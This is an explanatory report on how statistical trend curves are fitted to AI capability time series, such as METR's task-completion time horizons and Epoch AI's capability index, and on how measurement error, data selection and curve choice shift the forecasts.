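# Statistical trend models for AI benchmark and capability time series: how they are chosen and what they assume

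## What a capability time series is and what a trend model does with it

A capability time series is a sequence of dated scores that AI systems achieved on a test. Each system usually contributes one score, dated to the system's release. Forecasters fit a curve to the scores and extend it past the last one to estimate when a future system will reach a given level of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities, so the estimated dates also matter outside research.

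The AI literature uses "model" for both the AI being tested and the equation that describes its scores. This report uses "model" only for the equation and calls the AI a "system".

Two series will serve as examples. The first is from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It lists a time horizon for each system, which is the length of task the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. The second series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per system that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates jointly from many benchmarks.

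### Fitting a line to seven systems

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table below shows seven of these systems. The last two columns come from a straight line fitted to these seven points.

| System | Released | Horizon in minutes (METR's interval) | ln(horizon) | Value on the line, minutes | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
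| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 1.25 | 2.1 | +0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 1.28 | 6.9 | −0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 4.09 | 75 | −0.23 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 4.80 | 97 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 (58–170) | 4.62 | 117 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 5.37 | 172 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 5.77 | 297 | +0.07 |

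The line is the basic model of the field, and the one that Kwa and colleagues use:

ln(horizon) = a + b × date + residual

Ordinary least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of squared residuals. With the date measured in days since GPT-4's release, a is 0.741 and b is 0.00502. Each day therefore adds 0.00502 to the logarithm, which multiplies the horizon by about 1.005.

Doubling a quantity adds ln 2, or 0.693, to its logarithm, so the doubling time is ln 2 / b = 0.693 / 0.00502, or 138 days. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a slope, which assumes independent residuals, gives a 95% confidence interval of 111 to 181 days. METR's own estimate for systems released since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.

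To get a forecast, one sets the left-hand side to a target and solves for the date. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, which the line above reaches in late October 2027. Their central estimate, made in early 2025, was mid-2029. It was later mainly because their series, which began with GPT-2 in 2019, had a shallower slope, doubling only every 207 days. Both forecasts extrapolate far beyond what anyone can currently measure, as METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

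A nearer forecast is easier to check. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and for that date the line gives 7 hours 9 minutes. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, about 1.7 times as much. This looks like a bad miss, but the 95% prediction interval around the line runs from roughly 2 to 25 hours, so the result hardly counts against the model. Nor is it clear how much of the gap belongs to the system. With the publicly available tasks left out, METR's figure for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on the line. (In between, METR had also corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent systems by up to a fifth. The table predates the correction, and corrected values would probably lower the line's forecast somewhat.)

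The doubling time depends both on how fast systems improve and on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' ratings of AI output on labour-market tasks, estimates a doubling time of 2.7 months and cautions that the figure depends on this steepness. Suppose the log-odds of success equal c + g × date − k × ln(task length). At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so ln(horizon) = (c + g × date) / k, and the doubling time is k × ln 2 / g. If k is close to zero, success barely depends on length, and even a small g moves the horizon a long way. The doubling time is then very short even though the systems have hardly improved. Doubling times from different tests are therefore not directly comparable.

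### Residual, autocorrelation, stationarity

A residual is the gap between an observation and the value on the fitted line. On a logarithmic scale, it corresponds to a percentage difference. For example, o3's residual of +0.22 means that its horizon was about 24% longer than the line's value. Residuals contain measurement error, real differences between systems, and whatever the line does not capture.

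Autocorrelation is the correlation between values of a series, or between its residuals, at different dates. It is positive if a system above the line tends to be followed by another above it. The autocorrelation between neighbouring residuals in the table is −0.33. With seven points, the usual test distinguishes an estimate from zero only if it is above about 0.74 or below about −0.74, so this estimate is almost no evidence about the true autocorrelation.

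The simplest model of such dependence is the first-order autoregression:

residual now = φ × previous residual + new shock

The coefficient φ (phi) sets how much of a deviation carries over, and the shock is the part that could not be predicted from past data. Opus 4.6 has a residual of +0.52. If φ is 0.5, the expected residual of the next system is 0.26, or 30% above the line, and that of the one after it is 0.13, or 14%. If the line is at 600 minutes on the next release date, the line alone forecasts 600 minutes and the autoregression forecasts about 780. The two forecasts are the same when φ is zero, while a φ of one means that the deviation never fades and the whole path shifts upward permanently.

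The autoregression treats each move from the previous system to the next as a single step, even though the steps in the table range from 36 days (o3 to Claude Opus 4) to 476 days (GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation stay the same over time. The log horizons are not stationary, since the first two average 1.27 and the last two 5.57. The residuals around the line may be stationary, provided φ lies between −1 and 1 and the line is the right one. Stationarity matters because a forecaster estimates φ from the past and applies it to the future, which makes sense only if the relation between neighbouring values does not change. Analysts try to make a series stationary by subtracting a trend curve or by differencing, which means working with the changes from one value to the next.

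### Successive systems, or successive test items

METR's series and the ECI each measure successive systems on a single scale. The horizontal axis shows release dates, and a rising line means newer systems are better. Another kind of series looks much the same on a chart, but the system stays fixed and the dates of the test items vary.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on items grouped by year. Both versions scored higher on later items when the questions were drawn from news articles, but lower on later items when the task was to predict scientific citations. Because the systems themselves had not changed, the slope reflects how well later material suits a system whose knowledge stops at some date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated about 31,500 questions from daily news and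 found that, between January 2020 and December 2024, performance fell on average by 21.55% on true/false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions.

*Mind the Gap* (2021) had already reported this effect. It describes an experiment with eleven language models trained on equal amounts of text, where each model's training data ended six months earlier than the previous model's. The longer the gap between the end of a model's training data and the test text from 2018–2019, the worse the model predicted that text.

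This distinction determines which methods and findings apply. Series of test items come in regular yearly or monthly steps, and a researcher can produce a whole series for any system. Thomas and colleagues found that on such data, a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value, cut the average error by about a third at yearly resolution compared with the mean of all past years. The same forecast would always be too low for a list of record-setting systems, because every new record is higher than the last. Some benchmarks replace their questions while new systems keep arriving, so their scores reflect changes in both, and a trend line cannot cleanly separate the two.

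### Choosing a form before estimating it

In time-series analysis, "model identification" means choosing the form of a model before estimating its parameters. (Econometricians also use "identification" for the question of whether data can determine a parameter at all.) In the example above, choosing to fit one straight line to log horizons was identification, and computing a = 0.741 and b = 0.00502 was estimation. The interval of 111 to 181 days accounts only for estimation error, not for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong form.

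ARIMA(p,d,q) is a common family of models, formally defined in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (2026). Here p is the number of earlier values in the equation, d is the number of times the analyst differences the series, and q is the number of earlier shocks in the equation. The first-order autoregression is ARIMA(1,0,0). *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), which describes the forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database, reports that practitioners typically consider choosing these orders subjective and complex, and calls this a significant barrier to using the method.

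For AI capabilities, analysts have to make several other choices before they choose the orders, and they have very little data to guide them. METR's older series had 33 systems and its newer one had 14. Epoch AI's two lists of record-setters, one for reasoning systems and one for non-reasoning systems, contain 23 in total.

A forecaster first chooses which data points to include. Those interested in the frontier often keep only systems that were the best at release, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does for its estimate of 0.55 capability units a year (0.45 to 0.67). This suits the question but discards data, cutting METR's 33 systems to 17 and its 14 to 11. Coverage is also incomplete, since METR tests only what its capacity allows and had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it last revised its list in May 2026. Release dates can be disputed too. Epoch AI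 lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo under 25 January 2024, and using that date in the table shortens the doubling time from 138 to 135 days.

The choice of scale has much larger effects. Fitting a straight line to the raw minutes instead of their logarithms gives GPT-4 a horizon of minus 44 minutes and puts the one-month horizon around the year 2129. That line is easy to reject. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, finds that linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves fit the existing data equally well while their forecasts diverge. Curves differ most at the ends, where a short series has few points.

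A trend model can also include breakpoints, dates at which the trend changes speed. METR gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The shorter doubling times may reflect an acceleration, or they may result from fitting shorter and shorter stretches of a noisy series. A breakpoint splits the sample, so each slope is estimated from only a handful of systems. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their separate 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven frontier systems.

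Whether to difference a series depends on whether shocks fade or last, which is seldom clear from a short series. With φ at 0.8, a shock takes about ten steps to shrink to a tenth of its size. That is half the length of a 20-system series, so slow fading is hard to distinguish from no fading. The number of lags is also hard to choose. An autocorrelation must exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero in a series of 15, and about 0.36 in a series of 30, so moderate dependence will usually go unnoticed. Lags also use up observations. The largest lag in an ARIMA model is p + d, so an ARIMA(2,1,0) model uses the three previous values and lacks a full history for the first three systems.

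A forecaster cannot make these choices one at a time. Epoch AI's record score barely rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2 points) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), but by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. A straight line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 passes about ten points above Claude 3 Opus, and every other record-setter in between except GPT-5.5 Pro also lies below the line. Such a long run of residuals with the same sign could come from strong autocorrelation, a missed breakpoint or a curve fitted with a straight line. The forecaster can repair the fit with a lag, a second slope or a quadratic term, and each repair leads to a different forecast.

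## How test results become a dated series

Part of every residual comes from error in estimating the data point itself. METR's horizon of 320 minutes or Epoch AI's ECI score of 150 is a parameter of a separate statistical model, fitted to raw test results before anyone fits a trend. Errors made at this stage carry over into the trend.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's enlarged task suite of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, groups similar tasks into about 80 families. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate, according to the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

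Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR models the results with a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

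For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 719 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.6. With these values, the fitted curve predicts that the system has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR has no data on tasks long enough that the curve predicts near-certain failure.

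METR estimates h and β by picking the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine near-copies count as three tasks. It gets the confidence interval from the spread of results after repeatedly redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. METR says the error is usually a factor of about two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

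### METR's review of March 2026

The fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth was a penalty on steep curves. Until METR corrected it on 3 March 2026, its software subtracted a term proportional to β² from the likelihood. This is a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme (regularisation), but it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system passes most of the tasks in the suite, so the data fix the height of its curve mainly at task lengths shorter than its 50% point. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so strong systems received horizons that were too long. Weak systems received horizons that were too short, because the data fix their curves mainly at task lengths beyond the 50% point.

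METR then reviewed its other assumptions, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because that system was closest to the end of the suite.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard model after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes set to "passed" | about 9 h |
| One slope β shared by all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
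| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the horizon is shorter even though the results are better. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. A failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at 50%. These failures therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, which again moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR removed them, the fitted curve was much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

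METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, including some with thicker tails, a ceiling just below 100% or no fixed formula. Across the reasonable ones, the estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and a factor of two for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. Using a single slope for all systems gave the best predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

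Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks comes from very few results. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most systems. But Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four public AI research tasks. It passed two of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had passed them on 0% and 25% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

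Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This produced the 7 h 38 min estimate, which METR considers very rough. For frontier systems, it cannot rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

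All of these alternatives lie inside the published confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). This is only limited reassurance, because nearly all lie on the same side of the central estimate.

### Why errors in the newest points tilt the line

If one point in a least-squares fit is wrong by an amount e on the log scale, the slope changes by

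e × (x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the date of that point, x̄ is the average date and the sum runs over all points. An error in the middle of the series hardly affects the slope, while an error at either end affects it most. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out, because the distances from the average date sum to zero. It moves the line up or down without tilting it.

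Adding Opus 4.6 to the seven systems fitted earlier gives a doubling time of 133 days if its horizon is 11 h 59 min, and 138 days if it is 7 h 11 min. The difference is small because the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 constrain the early end of the trend line. If the forecaster keeps only the six systems released since February 2025, the same change moves the doubling time from 107 to 128 days and the date of a one-month horizon from early April to late August 2027. Analysts use short windows to look for a recent acceleration, so the least certain measurements have the most influence on whether they find one.

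This also explains how individual horizons can be uncertain while the long-run trend is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the trend. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

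ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, the newest horizons would be too low, and the true slope would be steeper than the measured one. Errors in expert estimates could bias the slope in either direction. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to METR, its researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in long tasks could lead it to misjudge the acceleration of 2025.

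### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI has no tasks of its own, and most of the benchmarks behind it cover only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which rests on one equation:

score of system m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This is the curve METR uses, except that an unknown difficulty replaces the logarithm of human time.

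Suppose system A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and system B scores 90%. If the benchmark's slope, α, is 1, B is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 units, above A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 10% and system C scores 50%. If α is also 1 there, C is 2.2 units above B and so 4.4 above A, even though A and C never took the same test. If α is 2 on the harder benchmark, C is only 1.1 units above B and 3.3 above A. The distance between old and new systems therefore depends on the slopes, which Epoch AI must estimate from systems with results on several benchmarks.

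The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It excludes systems with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. A least-squares routine estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The data don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, because predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every C and D, or if every α is doubled and every C and D is halved. The paper fixes both by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150 according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). One unit in the paper corresponds to roughly 23 index points.

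A single number doesn't fully capture capability, as the paper concedes. Claude systems do better than the equation predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, so the choice of benchmarks affects which systems rank highest. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any system's answers. Guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-option test, and errors in an answer key may keep even the best systems well below 100%.

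Data are again scarcest at the frontier. Few systems score well on the newest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat lower end of the curve, and according to the paper, the routine probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. Because the routine fits everything jointly, a new result for one system can also change the estimates for others. METR fits each system separately, so its old values don't change until it changes the tasks or the method.

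### What a step on the scale means

On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so going from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Log scales suit quantities that can grow without limit. For a score between 0% and 100%, analysts more often use the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches both ends of the range. Moving from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the logit, compared with 0.41 for moving from 50% to 60%, because it halves the failure rate.

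The stretching also magnifies noise. On a test of 200 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.02 to the logit of a system that had 100 right, but 0.70 to that of a system that had 198 right. A perfect score has no finite logit. The transformation can straighten a curve that flattens near its ceiling, but the points there become very uncertain.

Neither scale guarantees that equal steps are equal gains in ability. METR's model assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's own data, with 26 systems and the same 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve f, the same for every system:

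log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log of human time)

The estimated f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

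If ability rises at a steady rate v, the logarithm of the horizon rises at a rate proportional to v divided by the slope of f. Where f has a third of its usual slope, the log horizon rises three times as fast, so the chart shows progress speeding up even though ability is still rising at the same rate. Among the seven systems above, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next on the list, had one of 60 minutes, a gap that covers most of the flat stretch.

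This affects METR's published values less than one might expect, because the straight line METR fits through the flat stretch does not reflect the burst. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, their ability estimates match METR's log horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. A forecaster can therefore treat METR's series as a reasonable record of ability on these tasks, but the conversion into minutes is doubtful, mainly for systems of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

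Their evidence for the new curves is good but not overwhelming. On task families left out of the fit, both models beat the shared-slope logistic model on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual systems the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. A forecast of a one-month horizon assumes that f continues as a straight line, and another flat or steep stretch would change the forecast date even if ability kept growing at the same pace.

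### Which systems to plot, and on which dates

Release dates are irregular, and developers choose them. If a company splits one improvement into five releases, the chart gains four points without any extra progress. Epoch AI therefore prepares each series in four ways. Applied to the seven systems from March 2023 to November 2025, they give different doubling times:

| Way of choosing points | What the analyst plots | Doubling time |
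|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Each system that beat all earlier ones, once, at its release date | 137 days |
| Named releases | Mainline numbered systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, whether or not they set a record | 138 days |
| Daily maximum | One value for every day: the best score available so far | 152 days |
| Daily interpolated | One value for every day, on straight lines between successive records | 129 days |

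Claude Opus 4 is the only one of the seven that set no record, since its 101 minutes fell short of o3's 121. The first two rows differ only in whether they include it, if one counts all seven as mainline releases. In the daily maximum, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6 minutes fill 476 of 987 days, while Claude Opus 4.5 appears only on the last day. The interpolated version replaces that plateau with a steady climb to 60 minutes. (METR also measured systems from 2024 that would fill part of the gap, so a complete list would probably show smaller differences.)

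Epoch AI includes interpolation because it keeps frequent releases from looking like fast progress. But the interpolated value for December 2024 depends on a system released in February 2025, so it uses information no forecaster had at the time. Both daily versions also turn six measurements into almost a thousand values, which a standard formula for uncertainty would treat as independent. Epoch AI reports that its broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

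Recent systems also enter a METR series late, because a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks and METR tends to prioritize systems whose autonomy it is assessing for risk. A record may therefore enter the series long after its release date, or never.

### Revised values and readings beyond a test's range

Points already in a series can also change. When METR introduced its 1.1 suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. For the same seven systems and dates, the fitted doubling time is 174 days with the old values and 138 days with the new ones.

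METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It believes the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. Part of the change came from new testing software. On the original tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. A forecast can appear to fail because METR has since revised its earlier estimates, so anyone checking an old forecast needs to know which version of the series the forecaster used.

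A different problem arises when a system becomes too capable for the test. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval stretches to 66 hours. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours in May 2026, with its entry for Claude Mythos Preview. A forecaster should treat such a reading as a lower bound. Entering the central estimate as an ordinary point lets a very uncertain number strongly influence the slope, while leaving the estimate out removes the most capable system and biases the slope downwards.

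Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has since added some. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results for publicly available systems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but systems remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

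The new suite raises the ceiling but creates another break in the series. To join old values to new ones, a forecaster needs systems that METR has measured on both suites. In January 2026 METR left out more than half of the systems on its older list, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them and partly because the oldest needed different software to run the tasks. It carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its doubling time for the full period since 2019 combines results from both suites.

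## Choosing a trend curve

The forecaster must then choose what kind of curve to fit to the points, and METR's procedure does not determine that choice. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so the straight line on its logarithmic chart is only an observation about past systems.

### The candidates and what they imply

In the table below, t is time and y is the quantity on the vertical axis, such as an ECI score or ln(horizon). The last column assumes that y is ln(horizon) and is rising.

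| Curve | Formula | What it implies for the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The doubling time stays the same |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | With c above zero, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the horizon is finite on every date |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The doubling time shrinks if p is above 1 and lengthens if p is below 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | The pace of doubling itself grows by a fixed percentage each year |
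| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite on the date t₀ |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Growth speeds up until the date m (the inflection), then slows as y approaches a ceiling L |

The name of a curve depends on the scale. A trend that is linear in ln(horizon) is exponential in minutes, and one that is exponential in ln(horizon) is double exponential in minutes. A "linear" trend in the ECI and an "exponential" trend in METR's horizons can therefore describe the same steady progress.

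The choice of curve makes a large difference even over short periods. For the seven systems from the first section, a quadratic in ln(horizon) has a doubling time of 330 days in March 2023 and about 85 days in November 2025. The quadratic reaches a one-month horizon in early November 2026, almost a year before the straight line does.

Some forecasters justify a curve by the mechanism that would produce it. If the horizon H grows in proportion to its size (dH/dt = rH), the curve is exponential. If better systems also speed up research, growth might instead follow dH/dt = rH², which gives a hyperbola. A limit L on H, as in dH/dt = rH(1 − H/L), gives a logistic curve.

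All three mechanisms are plausible for AI. Kwa and colleagues expect the automation of AI research to speed up the trend and limits on computing power to slow it somewhat. They also argue that the horizon could become infinite, because a system that could complete every task a human expert can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have no finite 50% horizon. If developers ever build such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. This argument doesn't show when that would happen, and the trend could follow a straight line for many years before then.

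### How much better must a more flexible curve fit?

An extra parameter can never make the best least-squares fit worse, because the fitting routine can always set it to zero. A forecaster who picks the curve with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS) will therefore always pick the most flexible one. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, has the same weakness, and is close to 1 for almost any rising curve fitted to a steeply rising series. For the seven systems, R² is 0.959 for the line and 0.977 for the quadratic, a difference that looks trivial given how far apart their forecasts are.

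Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter. For least-squares fits with independent, normally distributed residuals, the usual three are:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the residuals. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest value. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same process. AICc corrects AIC's tendency to favour overly flexible models in small samples. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates which model is most probable given the data, assuming all were equally probable beforehand. BIC has a larger penalty per parameter than AIC when there are eight or more points.

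A straight line has three parameters (a, b and the variance) and a quadratic has four. The extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC penalty, so for a series of 15 systems the quadratic has the lower AIC only if 15 × ln(RSS ratio) is below −2, where the ratio is the quadratic's RSS divided by the line's. The ratio must therefore be below e^(−2/15), or 0.875, which means the RSS must fall by about 12%. Under BIC the extra penalty is ln 15, or 2.71, and the required fall is about 17%. Under AICc the correction term rises from 24/11 to 40/10, so the total extra penalty is 3.82 and the required fall is about 22%.

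| Points in the series | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 24% | 86% |
| 15 | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| 30 | 6% | 11% | 9% |

*Fall in RSS needed before each criterion prefers a quadratic to a line*

For the seven systems, the quadratic cuts the RSS by 44%. The quadratic therefore has the lower AIC and BIC, but the line has a much lower AICc, so the choice of criterion moves the forecast by a year. AICc is the better guide here because four parameters are a lot to estimate from seven points. More elaborate curves need a larger improvement in fit to justify their extra parameters. Two separate lines have five parameters, and with 15 points they must cut the RSS of a single line by about 43% to have a lower AICc.

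Kwa and colleagues reached a similar judgement without calculating a criterion. In an appendix on alternative curves, they report that linear and hyperbolic curves in minutes fit poorly, while the exponential fits with an R² of at least 0.96. They also considered a double exponential, but it is almost identical to an exponential when its growth parameter is small. Because they had only 12 frontier systems, they thought extra parameters were more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast. This is a reasonable argument for starting with the simple curve, but it doesn't show that the trend is exponential.

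Information criteria such as AIC are comparable only between curves fitted to the same points on the same scale, so the AIC of a curve fitted to minutes cannot be compared with that of a curve fitted to their logarithms. The formulas also assume that the residuals are independent, but those of successive AI systems may not be.

### Testing curves on later data

In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits each curve to the earliest part of the series, forecasts the later systems, and records the errors. The analyst then adds one system to the fitted part and repeats this until no later systems remain. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually forecast badly, so the method needs no penalty formula, and flexibility counts against a curve only when it makes the forecasts worse.

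The table below does this for the seven systems, with Claude Opus 4.6 as an eighth to forecast. All values are in minutes.

| Last system in the fit | System forecast | Line | Quadratic | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | 149 | 305 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 251 | 1,146 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 287 | 800 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 429 | 792 | 719 |

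Analysts usually summarise such errors with the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. On the log scale, the RMSE is 0.34 for the line and 0.81 for the quadratic, which correspond to typical misses by factors of 1.4 and 2.2. The line is clearly more accurate here, mainly because the quadratic missed Claude Opus 4.5 so badly.

But the quadratic was much closer on the latest forecast, the only one for which it had seven data points. With METR's 431-minute estimate for Opus 4.6 on private tasks, the line is closer on that forecast too. Four forecasts of three systems are a very small test, and the forecasts in the second and third rows share a target and most of their data. Cross-validation tests curves on what a forecaster cares about, but it can't make up for the lack of information in a short series.

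### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough comparison so far is the study that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It asks whether progress has accelerated, and uses four measures of capability:

| Measure | Basis | First training set ends |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, plus an older result for GPT-3.5 that extends the series back to March 2022 | June 2024 |
| METR's 50% horizon, in logs | The Time Horizon 1.1 suite | January 2024 |
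| Combined Math Index | Results on individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, including MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 Index | A benchmark in which systems write working code | January 2025 |

Epoch AI built the last two indices itself, using the same kind of curve as the ECI to put systems and questions on one scale. It then fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. The first five are the linear, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic curves from the table of candidates above. The sixth, y = a + t(b + c × ln t), accelerates very gently. The seventh is a line whose slope may change at one date, and Epoch AI used BIC to decide whether to include the change. The eighth is two independent lines, one for "reasoning" systems, which produce intermediate steps before their answer, and one for all others.

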